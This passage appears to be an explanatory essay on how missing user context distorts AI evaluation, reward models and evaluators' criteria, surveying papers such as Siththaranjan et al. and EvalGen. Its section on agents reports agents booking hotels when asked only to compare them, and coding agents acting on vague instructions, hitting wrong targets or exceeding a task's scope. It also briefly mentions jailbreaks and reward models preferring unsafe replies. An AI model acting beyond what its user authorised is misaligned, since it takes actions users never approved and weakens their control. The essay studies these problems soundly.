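| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 19% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 2% |

The figure for open-ended queries overstates the problem, since a question can have many acceptable answers without depending much on who asks it. The next step gives a more useful estimate: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each judged whether a query needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 queries (53%) did. However, the models made these judgments without input from the people who had sent the queries.

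The same models then wrote the missing context as follow-up questions with a choice of answers. For the coffee query, a question might be "Do you have hypertension?", with the answer "Yes". For a five-day holiday in Switzerland, the questions covered the traveller's budget, interests and companions. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models rated as important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each so that the answers described one consistent user.

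Malaviya and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the usual one, neither the models nor the evaluators see any context beyond the query. In the second, only the evaluators see the context, as at the broadband company. In the third, both see it. For each arrangement, the researchers compared three pairs of models on 100 queries. Three people judged each pair of replies, for a total of 2,700 ratings across the three arrangements. Panels of five LLM judges did the same for all 1,881 queries.

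Evaluators agreed more when they had context. Without it, between 66% and 71% of people's votes matched the majority, depending on the pair of models. Context raised that share by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points in five of the six comparisons and by almost 9 in the other. For LLM judges, the gains ranged from about 3 to 11 points.

The evidence is much stronger for the LLM judges. All six of their gains were statistically significant, while only one of the six gains for people was, the one of almost 9 points. The human sample was also far smaller, so this doesn't show that context matters less to people. Without context, these evaluators agreed little more than they would have by guessing. If three people guessed, and each called a tie one time in five, about 65% of their votes would match the majority by chance.

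People who saw the context also had to mark whether each reply satisfied each of the follow-up answers before giving their overall preference, while people without context gave only a preference. The LLM judges were likewise instructed to choose the reply that took more of the context into account. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have come from giving evaluators a shared checklist. A group with a general checklist (is the reply correct, complete and clear?) and no facts about the user would have helped to separate the two effects.

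The same doubt applies to the reasons evaluators gave. With context, the share of written justifications based on surface qualities such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This may be because evaluators rely on style when they don't know what the user needs, or because evaluators who had just worked through nine questions about content had plenty of content to mention. People also often misidentify the reasons for their choices.

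### Did context change the winner?

Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can reverse the ranking of two models. Their clearest example compares GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives the percentage of queries on which most evaluators preferred each model. The remaining queries were ties.

| Who saw the context | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Gemini 49, GPT-4o 40 | Gemini 53, GPT-4o 39 |
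| Evaluators only | Gemini 51, GPT-4o 41 | GPT-4o 54, Gemini 46 |
| Evaluators and models | GPT-4o 53, Gemini 33 | GPT-4o 68, Gemini 32 |

The middle row is the fairest test of whether context changes evaluators' minds, because the replies are the same as in the row above. People's ranking did not change there, or for the other two pairs of models. It reversed for two of the three pairs once the models had the context too, but people were then judging new replies, so the reversals don't show that people reconsidered the same reply when they learned who was asking. GPT-4o may have been better than Gemini at using what it knew about the user. A test without context may therefore pick the wrong model for people who explain their circumstances.

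The LLM judges reversed their rankings on identical replies for all three pairs, although one of those rankings had been nearly tied. The human results also come from few queries. Gemini's lead among people without context works out to 40 queries to 33, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4o's later lead of 48 to 30 is borderline.

All the models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the rankings no longer matter. The size of the effect might also differ today. If a model answered the coffee question separately for people with and without high blood pressure, evaluators would have to assume less.

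Models' answers also appear to be written for a particular kind of user, even when the query doesn't describe one. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without context and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how well the answers would suit different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit people with a basic grasp of the topic better than experts, and they also favoured Western cultures, middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. On a sample of 75 queries, human ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for economic circumstances, so the finding about income is the least secure. Evaluators who have the same sort of user in mind will approve these answers without noticing that they suit other people less well.

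### Could evaluators have named what was missing?

Supplying context can show that it matters to a judgement, but not that the evaluator would have thought of it herself. In this experiment, language models wrote the questions and people only checked them. Malaviya and colleagues showed a sample of the questions, covering 154 queries, to 251 people, who rated about 76% of them as important. It is much easier to agree that hypertension matters once somebody has mentioned it than to think of it while reading a question about coffee.

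A different experiment could measure this. Before judging, evaluators would list everything they wanted to know about the user. The researchers would then reveal further facts one at a time and record which ones changed the verdict. If an evaluator never asked about the user's health but switched replies on learning about the hypertension, that would show that her judgement depended on something she hadn't listed.

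The format also favours context that is easy to put into words. The models had to offer short, distinct answers, such as "Economy", "Mid-range" or "Luxury" for a holiday budget. This would suit the broadband company's missed visit, but not its staff's sense of what counts as a decent apology.

Even when evaluators had about nine facts about the user, their agreement reached only 71% to 76%. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from facts the list left out, and some from criteria that evaluators hold but can't state. Some evaluators may also have had no real preference between the replies.

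### Values and the situations they belong to

Longer lists of facts may not be enough if the criteria themselves change with the situation. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that the criteria do change. Their conference paper presents no new data. It draws on feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they know. They use "situation" to mean a particular user, with a history and a mood, dealing with a particular AI system in particular surroundings at one point in time.

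They argue that values vary between situations in three ways. First, people interpret the same value differently. Fairness, for example, may mean doing the best for whoever is worst off or treating like cases alike. Second, the same interpretation can require different actions. Someone who wants to protect the worst off should worry about approving loans that people can't repay, but in a hospital they should worry more about missed diagnoses. Third, people rank values differently, for example when free speech conflicts with protection from hate speech.

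On this view, annotation removes much of the context that gave a judgement its meaning. Arzberger and colleagues imagine an annotator under acute stress who asks a model for advice about stress and chooses a sympathetic reply over practical suggestions. The label records which reply she chose but not the state she was in, so the model is trained as if she preferred sympathy in every situation. Later users who want practical help may get less of it.

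Their remedy is to record the annotator's situation and reasons along with the choice, and to keep collecting this information from users after release. They concede that no system could capture all the factors that affect a judgement, which they describe as nearly infinite. But they don't think every situation needs its own treatment, because situations have a lot in common and people can often be grouped by culture or location.

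A company that recorded all this would still have to decide how to use it. In the stress example, the annotator is also the user, so her stress is a good reason to prefer sympathy. If she were judging replies to a stranger, the same stress would be a distortion the company should try to remove. A record of her mood would be useful in both cases, but the company couldn't tell from it which case applied.

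A user's general preferences don't always apply to the situation at hand. A broadband customer who likes short messages, for instance, may want only a time when she is rebooking an engineer, but every detail when she is about to sign a two-year contract. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individuals, but acknowledges that one person's preferences also shift with the task and the situation. *PairPref* (2026) tests how AI assistants that remember their users handle such shifts. Each item has two versions with the same preference and request but different situations, and the assistant should follow the preference in only one of them. In both versions it chooses from the same four replies: one that follows the preference, one that departs from it and says so, one that departs from it silently, and one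 that answers a different request.

### Actions nobody thought to forbid

A user can ignore a chatbot's answer if it suits someone else's situation, but an AI agent may already have acted by the time anyone judges it. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a browser. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agents' risky actions, a user asks an agent to compare the prices and ratings of three nearby hotels, and it books one. Few people would think to add "but don't book anything" to such a request. *HINTBench* counts the booking as a violation even if everything goes smoothly, because the user authorised only a comparison. The objection is non-basic in Sen's sense, since another user might have asked for that booking.

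Other instructions don't specify which action the user wants. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, gives the example "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. The test requires the agent to point out the ambiguity or offer the alternatives. A user who meant archiving may not realise the instruction was ambiguous until the agent has deleted the messages.

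*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) measured how often coding agents act on unclear instructions. The researchers gave agents DevOps tasks, which involve running and updating software systems, and varied how clearly the instructions stated the intended result and the target, meaning the thing to act on. Agents acted in 72.3% of runs when the intent was clearest and 58.5% when it was vaguest. Making the target vaguer had a similar effect. Even with the vaguest intent, the most cautious system acted in 36.4% of runs, and the coding tool OpenCode running the model DeepSeek-v4 acted in 81.3%. That combination made up a large share of the runs, so it pulls the overall averages towards its own results.

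Agents were about as likely to act when an operation was broad or irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it was limited (65.5%). A person given the same vague instruction would probably hesitate more before wiping a database than before restarting a program, and whoever wrote the instruction may have been relying on that. DeepSeek-v4 completed the task safely more often than any other model, in 36.8% of runs, but it also had the highest rates of acting on the wrong target (31.8%) and exceeding the task's scope (44.4%), so a company that counted only successes would have chosen the model most prone to these errors.

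An agent can sometimes discover an unstated requirement by exploring its surroundings, though the broadband chatbot had no chance to do so. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 simulated scenarios in which a simple request comes with an unstated requirement that the agent can discover, concerning, for example, privacy, accessibility or the risk of a catastrophe. The best of 16 models passed only 48.3% of the scenarios.

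*AM-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on tasks with missing information, found that they complied less well when constraints were unclear and seldom asked about them. It recommends that users specify in advance which data an agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. A user might say, for example, whether permission to read a report includes permission to open the records behind it. These recommendations follow from the results, but the researchers did not test whether they work. They will help users who know what limits they want but haven't written them down, but will do much less for users who discover a limit only when an agent crosses it.

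These tests reveal little about how common that second kind of user is, because they score agents against limits that the researchers had already put into words. A more direct study would have system administrators list everything an agent must not do, let it work, and then show them a log of its actions. The researchers would count the actions that the administrators reject but their lists don't rule out. The study could also give some administrators ten minutes to write the list and others a whole day. If the extra time prevented most such rejections, the administrators had known their limits but failed to mention them. If it made little difference, they probably formed many of those limits only as they read the log.

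## What does a reward model learn when the context is missing?

A reward model still learns to score every output when evaluators rely on facts it doesn't receive. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for such facts and proved that standard training combines judgements made in different contexts by the Borda count, an old voting rule that nobody chose for this purpose.

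### From choices to a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues write an output's value to an evaluator as $u(a, z)$, where $a$ is the output and $z$ is the hidden context. At the broadband company, $a$ is a reply and $z$ might be whether an engineer missed a visit to this customer. The reviewer picks the reply with the higher $u$ in the context she sees. The reward model receives only $a$, so it must give each reply one score, $\hat{u}(a)$, for all contexts.

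The definition of the missing context, $z$, is very broad. If a developer pools labels from many people, $z$ includes who made each choice, and if a developer merges datasets, it includes the instructions each evaluator was following. It even includes a passing lapse of attention. The results therefore apply to nearly all preference data, but the definition does not distinguish a missed visit from an accidental click.

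With enough labels, a learner can find out how often evaluators prefer one output to another across all contexts. Call this $p(a,b)$, with a tie counting as half. An output's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs, and the sum includes a comparison of $a$ with itself, which counts as ½. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century Frenchman who proposed giving election candidates a point for every rival a voter ranks below them.

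The theorem is that fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs in exactly the order of their Borda counts. The proof is short. Fitting stops when no small change to any score would improve the match with the labels. Setting the derivative to zero shows that at this point, for every output, the wins the model predicts add up to the wins in the data:

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat{u}(a)-\hat{u}(b))}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b) = n \cdot BC(a)$$

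With the list of scores it is compared with held fixed, the left side is a strictly increasing function of $\hat{u}(a)$. The function is the same for every output, so a higher score goes with a higher Borda count, and vice versa. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on extreme scores to guarantee that a solution exists. The penalty adds another increasing term, so the argument still holds.

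### A large benefit to a minority

Suppose the broadband company's chatbot can send a short reply, *a*, with the next free appointment, or a longer reply, *b*, that offers a call from a manager. For the 80% of customers with a routine problem, *a* is worth 1 and *b* is worth 0. The other 20% stayed home for an engineer who never came, and for them *a* is worth 0 and *b* is worth 10.

The expected utility of a reply is its average worth across customers. For *a* it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and for *b* it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, so *b* is much better on average. But the reviewer, who can see each account, chooses *a* in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted model puts *a* ahead by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39 points. A chatbot trained on these scores will learn to send the short reply to everyone.

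Collecting more labels would not help. If the manager's call were worth only 2 to the customers who had been let down, *b*'s expected utility would be 0.4 and the company would be right to prefer *a*, but the reviewer would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of cases like this to prove that no method of learning from choices alone can always rank outputs by expected utility. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit on choosing between whole language models. Comparisons don't record how much a gain on one prompt is worth against a loss on another, so any method that uses only comparisons must make that trade-off arbitrarily.

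If the reviewer instead rated each reply by its worth to the customer, ordinary regression would recover the averages of 0.8 and 2. But her scale would have to stay the same from day to day and match her colleagues' scales, which would be hard to achieve, given how often the PRISM annotators scored similar items differently.

Ignoring how strongly people feel also has an advantage, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, it could be dangerous to cater to whichever group has the most extreme preferences. They also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, independently of the others, the fitted scores generally still rank outputs by expected utility. A reviewer's wandering attention may come close to meeting this condition, but a missed visit does not, because it makes one reply better and the other worse.

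### A third reply changes the winner

Under the Borda rule, an output's rank also depends on which other outputs evaluators compare it with. Suppose evaluators compare three replies, and from best to worst they rank them *a*, *b*, *c* in 60% of contexts and *b*, *c*, *a* in the other 40%. The table shows how often each reply wins.

| Reply | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Borda count |
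|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| *b* | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| *c* | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

If the company compares only *a* and *b*, *a* wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. Once it adds *c*, *b* gets the highest score because *b* beats *c* in every context and *a* does not. Evaluators' preferences between *a* and *b* have not changed. Solving the equations for these figures puts *b* about 0.3 points ahead of *a*, so the fitted model predicts that evaluators will choose *b* over *a* 58% of the time, although they actually do so 40% of the time.

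This result is defensible because *b* never comes last, while *a* comes last in 40% of contexts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda's rule as favouring a compromise no group strongly objects to over a response with narrow majority support. That seems sensible for the tone of a greeting, but less so when each reply is right for one kind of customer and wrong for another, since a compromise may then suit neither. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the rule may help explain why some models feel like "the safe average", even without deliberate safety training.

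Borda's rule also rewards dishonesty. If the two rankings belong to two groups of evaluators, the 60% who like *a* best can make it win by pretending to prefer *c* to *b*, which lowers *b*'s count to 0.43. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but activists who rate a public chatbot's replies might.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score, and an equal chance of comparing every pair. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, in general, fitting finds the closest available match to evaluators' choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. In the example, if the company compares *a* with *b* more than twice as often as it compares either with *c*, then *a*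 ranks first again. The winner therefore depends partly on how the company chose which pairs to compare, and it may have chosen them for convenience.

The same problem arises in training without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that trains a chatbot directly on people's choices, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

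### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that at least reveals where hidden context is at work. In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each output instead of one. In the simpler of their two versions, each output has a mean score $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, and the probability that *a* beats *b* is

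$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead into a probability. The other version spreads the probability over ten fixed score levels.

The labels contain only choices, but they carry some information about how much a reply's score varies between contexts. A reply that everyone finds mediocre will nearly always beat bad replies and lose to good ones. A reply that half of evaluators love and half hate may have the same average score, but it will beat some excellent replies and lose to some poor ones. The model can fit this pattern only by giving the divisive reply a larger standard deviation. More labels won't remove this spread, because the spread represents real variation between contexts.

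The method also gives a figure for a whole dataset, similar to the "explained variance" of ordinary regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)] + \text{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much mean scores differ between outputs, and the extra term in the denominator measures the average spread of scores within an output. A value near 1 means the outputs account for almost all of the variation, while a low value means something outside them matters a lot.

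Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which evaluators judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. With the simpler version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels. The measure detected the mixture when the researchers combined the two sets of labels without recording which instruction applied, with $r^2$ falling to 0.53.

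This was a fairly easy case, because the researchers had strengthened the hidden context themselves. In the original data, most of the prompts with harmlessness labels were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which instruction the evaluator had followed. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data according to the opposite instruction. The result shows that the measure can detect a large difference added on purpose, but not how much hidden context an ordinary dataset contains. A low $r^2$ also doesn't identify the missing fact, and careless labelling could lower it too.

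However, the spread can make a reward model safer. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules, set helpfulness against harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the unsafe reply to a safe one in 25% of the 187 test cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked replies by the bottom end of their predicted spread, which penalises replies that score badly under either instruction. With the ten-level version, this reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on harmless requests fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the mean of the same spread gave 32%, worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from using the bottom end and not from predicting a spread alone. The researchers tested only how reward models ranked existing replies and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

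### Who held which view?

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that predicting a separate spread of values for each output leaves out which people value which outputs. Suppose a company plans to send its customers two messages, and each message is worth 10 to half of them and nothing to the rest. If the same half likes both messages, those customers get 20 and the others get nothing, but if each half likes a different message, everyone gets 10. Most people would consider the second outcome fairer, but the predicted spreads are identical.

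Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this is not an issue in the usual setting for language models, where the reward model scores one reply at a time. It matters in tasks with several steps because an evaluator's preferences last from one step to the next. An agent that books a trip, for example, could make a series of decisions that each please half of its users and end up always pleasing the same half.

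Their alternative is to learn a set of reward models, hoping that each group of evaluators will find one that fits. The program starts with many random candidates and puts the recorded choices in a random order. It takes the choices one at a time and discards every candidate that doesn't match, unless that would leave none. It repeats this with new orders and slightly altered candidates. Earlier choices take priority, so different orders keep candidates that suit different groups. A reward model is "Pareto optimal", roughly, if no other model does better on some choices without doing worse on others.

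In one simulation, an agent had to reach a goal through either of two doors. Half of the simulated evaluators wanted it to use the top door and half the bottom one. The method learned a route for each group without data on who belonged to which, while the comparison method learned only one route. The method had no such advantage on the jailbreak test, where its cautious version rated the unsafe reply higher 15% of the time, slightly more often than the best version of distributional preference learning. A company using the method would also need some choices from each new user to decide which reward model to apply.

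### Infer the context, then score the output

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, proposes first inferring the hidden context, which neither of these methods identifies, and then scoring each output given that context. At the broadband company, such a system might treat the word "still" in "my internet is still down" as a sign of an earlier problem and raise its estimate of the probability that an engineer has missed a visit.

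They show that this splits the reward model's error into two parts. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true lead of *a* over *b* in context $z$, and let $p_z$ be the probability of that context given the prompt. A hat marks the system's estimate. The true average lead is $\Delta = \sum_z p_z\Delta_z$, and the estimate is $\hat{\Delta} = \sum_z \hat{p}_z\hat{\Delta}_z$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p_z\hat{\Delta}_z$ gives

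$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \sum_z p_z(\Delta_z - \hat{\Delta}_z) + \sum_z \hat{\Delta}_z(p_z - \hat{p}_z)$$

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \underbrace{\sum_z p_z|\Delta_z - \hat{\Delta}_z|}_{\text{prediction error}} + \underbrace{\sum_z |\hat{\Delta}_z|\,|p_z - \hat{p}_z|}_{\text{context-inference error}}$$

Prediction error comes from misjudging the outputs in a known context, and context-inference error comes from misjudging which context applies. Context-inference error grows with how much the context matters.

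In the broadband company example, 20% of customers have had a missed visit. The short reply leads by 1 for routine customers and trails by 10 for those with a missed visit, so its true average lead is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. Suppose the system has learned these differences exactly but estimates that only 5% of customers have had a missed visit. It then calculates a lead of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and recommends the wrong reply. The prediction error is zero, so the whole mistake is the context-inference error, 1 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.15 = 1.65. More training in how to judge replies would not correct it, so the company would do better to connect the chatbot to the customer's account.

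With the account connected, the company wouldn't need an average. It could send the short reply to routine customers and offer the manager's call to the rest, without having to know whether that call was worth 2 or 10.

The bound doesn't show that the two-step method will have a smaller error than the standard one. More detailed contexts make outputs easier to judge but are harder to infer. At the extreme, a "context" could state which reply is better. Prediction error would then be zero, but inferring the context would require solving the original problem.

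### Do reward models use the context they get?

The method also fails if a reward model ignores the context. To test for this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of "reasonable preference reversals", with more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two replies depends entirely on the context. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza trade. Without the context, a reward model has no basis for preferring either essay, because the first is better for a student on a nutrition course and the second for a student in a business competition.

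GPT-4 Turbo, which had also generated the dataset, chose correctly 90% of the time when the context was a stated criterion, such as "considers the economic impact", but only 75% of the time when it was a scenario like the business competition. People who checked a sample of the scenarios agreed with the intended answer 95% of the time. Working out what a situation requires is evidently harder for a model than applying a written requirement. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on similar examples reached 98% on the criteria and 96% on the scenarios, so models can learn this skill, at least for examples from the same source.

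Models sometimes ignored the context. The researchers added an instruction to ordinary prompts saying that the user wanted examples of bad replies, so worse replies should score higher. The reward model UltraRM still agreed with the original voters on 72% of pairs from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them on 39%, but that figure would have been much lower if it had fully followed the instruction.

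Pitis and colleagues' most encouraging conclusion is that when users can't describe what they want, 16 to 32 of their choices can capture most of the benefit of knowing their profile. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo make choices on behalf of each. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to reconstruct each profile from some of those choices, and the smaller model used the reconstruction to predict the others. Without a profile, the smaller model predicted 53% of choices correctly. This rose to 64% with a profile reconstructed from two choices, 76% with one reconstructed from 32, and 80% with the true profile.

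Real users' profiles will probably be harder to infer. The same language model invented these users, made their choices and inferred their profiles, so its inferences may rely on assumptions that real people don't share. The pairs also came from a dataset in which every comparison depends on context, so each choice was unusually informative. Even so, one of the five profiles was hard to infer, and 32 choices raised accuracy for that user only from 53% to 61%.

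*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that adding users' past interactions directly to a reward model's input made its judgements worse. The paper suggests a remedy similar to the two-step method: a separate model first turns the history into a list of things the user is likely to want, and the reward model then grades replies against that list.

Other researchers skip the written profile and give the reward model examples of a person's choices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), for instance, treats the examples as evidence of a criterion they have in common. This would suit evaluators who can't put the criterion into words, but only if the reward model learns from which reply the person chose. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by reversing every choice in the examples, so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. The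 scores hardly changed. The reward model had presumably learned what the examples were about but not which replies the user preferred. The paper proposes adjusting a small part of the model's parameters for each user instead.

### When more labels help

Suppose a company's evaluators split evenly between two replies. If half firmly prefer one reply and half the other, the company should tailor replies to users. If each evaluator wavers from day to day, it should average out the noise. If nobody has a preference and they chose at random because the form required an answer, it should find out more about the situation. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two options cannot distinguish these cases, however many the company collects.

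Two changes to the data would separate them. If the company shows the same pair to the same evaluator again, it can compare how often two different people disagree, $D_{\text{different}}$, with how often one person disagrees with herself, $D_{\text{same}}$. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement between people and runs from 0 to 1. If the evaluators have firm but opposite preferences, different people disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with herself, so $\tau$ is 1. If everyone wavers, both rates are 50% and $\tau$ is 0. Both rates are also 50% if nobody has a preference, so the company also needs a "no preference" button to tell that case from wavering.

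The researchers derived these results mathematically and checked them only on simulated data. They assumed that an evaluator's second answer reflects her lasting preferences, not her memory of the first.

Repeats can also help locate a hidden fact if the company records the customer number as well as the evaluator's name. The broadband company has one reviewer, so differences between people can't explain why she sometimes prefers the short reply and sometimes the manager's call. If her answer stays the same for each customer but differs between customers, the cause is probably in their accounts. Somebody can then compare the accounts and notice the missed visits. Without customer numbers, ten thousand more labels would only give a more precise estimate of how often she prefers the short reply.

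None of this helps with context that never varies. Suppose every evaluator who compares the two replies about coffee pictures a healthy adult. They will all choose the reply about antioxidants, both now and next month. Nobody will press "no preference", and distributional preference learning will predict a narrow spread because the evaluators agree. The reward model will then favour the same reply for people with high blood pressure. To discover the assumption, the company would have to deliberately vary who is asking or find evaluators who picture somebody else.

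## What happens when evaluators are asked to state their criteria?

The broadband company could ask its reviewer to write down what she looks for instead of collecting more choices. Even if she knows her reasons unusually well, her list may be out of date by the end of the day, because grading replies can change what people look for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people who build products with language models write criteria and grade outputs in the same session, and called this change "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024).

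### How EvalGen turns criteria into checks

The participants were using EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues built for developers who need to check hundreds or thousands of outputs from one prompt. A developer can let GPT-4 suggest criteria, write her own, or grade at least five outputs first. She then edits the list of criteria. Each criterion must be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output stays under a word limit, and she chooses whether code or an LLM judge should check it. While GPT-4 writes candidate checks for each criterion, she grades outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with her grades.

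EvalGen measures this agreement with two quantities. Coverage, $C$, is the share of the outputs she called bad that fail at least one check. The false failure rate, $F$, is the share of the outputs she called good that fail at least one check. The alignment score combines them:

$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{2C(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}$$

The alignment score is high only if the checks catch most bad outputs and pass most good ones. In a trial on descriptions of Amazon products, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of bad outputs and wrongly failed 39% of good ones, for a score of 66%. An automatic system that chose its own criteria used nine checks but caught only 49% of bad outputs, and it wrongly failed the same share of good ones. On a second task, with transcripts of doctors' calls with patients, the two systems had equal scores, but EvalGen needed three checks instead of five.

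So a few criteria written by a person can be better than many generated by a machine. But the researchers both wrote these criteria and graded all the outputs, so they may have known what tended to go wrong.

### What people changed after seeing outputs

Shankar and colleagues then gave EvalGen to nine practitioners. The standard task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, excluding hashtags, and describe each one in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

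Five of the nine evaluators wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

Participants realised only as they graded that the rule about hashtags was ambiguous. Some outputs dropped the hash sign but kept the name, so "#Nike" in the tweet became "Nike" in the list. One participant accepted this, while another wanted Nike left out altogether. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the hash character, so it matched the first person's grades but not the second's. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third participant, who was also reconsidering the rule.

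Some participants changed their earlier grades to fit their new criteria. But one twice failed an output they didn't believe was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A reward model trained on those grades would learn a rule that the participant no longer accepted.

Two participants graded between five and ten outputs before choosing criteria. One of them found that this made the criteria easier to put into words, but still revised them later. Participants also had preferences they never listed as criteria. For example, one wanted "Nike" where another accepted "Nike Shoes". Shankar and colleagues asked the nine participants how well the finished checks matched their grades, and the median answer was 4 out of 7.

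Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people in one short session, and the study doesn't report how many grades changed. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. People might change their criteria again when given a new model or prompt.

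Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, heard a similar complaint from eight practitioners writing criteria for news headlines. One of them struggled because the tool made him define his criteria before it showed him any headlines. Pan and colleagues also found that people tend to start with accuracy and consider style later, so a list written early in a project may barely cover style.

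### Do specialists drift too?

People who have never thought about how to list names from tweets might be expected to change their minds, but dietitians and teachers have professional standards to draw on. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used services like theirs. Each person wrote criteria for three prompts, read three models' answers to each prompt, and then revised the criteria or added to them. Five language models did the same.

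Before reading any answers, the dietitians set limits on added sugar and targets for fibre, but none of them wrote a criterion about whether the answer was easy to understand. After reading the answers, they wrote an average of 4.2 such criteria each. The teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting beforehand and an average of 1.8 each afterwards, whereas the lay users had thought of formatting from the start.

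Other counts fell, including the dietitians' criteria about asking the client follow-up questions, which went from an average of 2.6 each to 0.6. The second count covers only new and revised criteria, so the drop doesn't mean the dietitians had stopped caring about follow-up questions.

Some additions corrected mistakes. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Others endorsed something an answer had done. After one answer began by telling the client that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say "right away" whether a product is ideal. The language models' additions described what was already in the answers and did not address errors or omissions.

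The experts', lay users' and models' criteria became more alike once they had all read the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues consider whether this change was drift or overfitting, in which criteria fit a particular set of answers too closely. A dietitian who reads three answers with bullet points may decide that bullet points are important, but she might have decided otherwise after reading three good answers without them.

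### When the evaluator moves towards the judge

EvalAssist is a tool in which the user writes a criterion, enters the verdict she expects for each output, and compares it with an LLM judge's verdict and explanation. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues had 15 practitioners use it on six tasks, for 131 evaluations in all.

The participants often meant different things by the same word. When they judged whether an email about an office party was inclusive, some required it to mention every culture's holidays and others required it to mention none. One participant thought inclusion was about money and checked that the email kept presents within a $40 budget. Each could have written a clear criterion for "inclusive", but a company that used only one of them would be wrong about what the other participants wanted.

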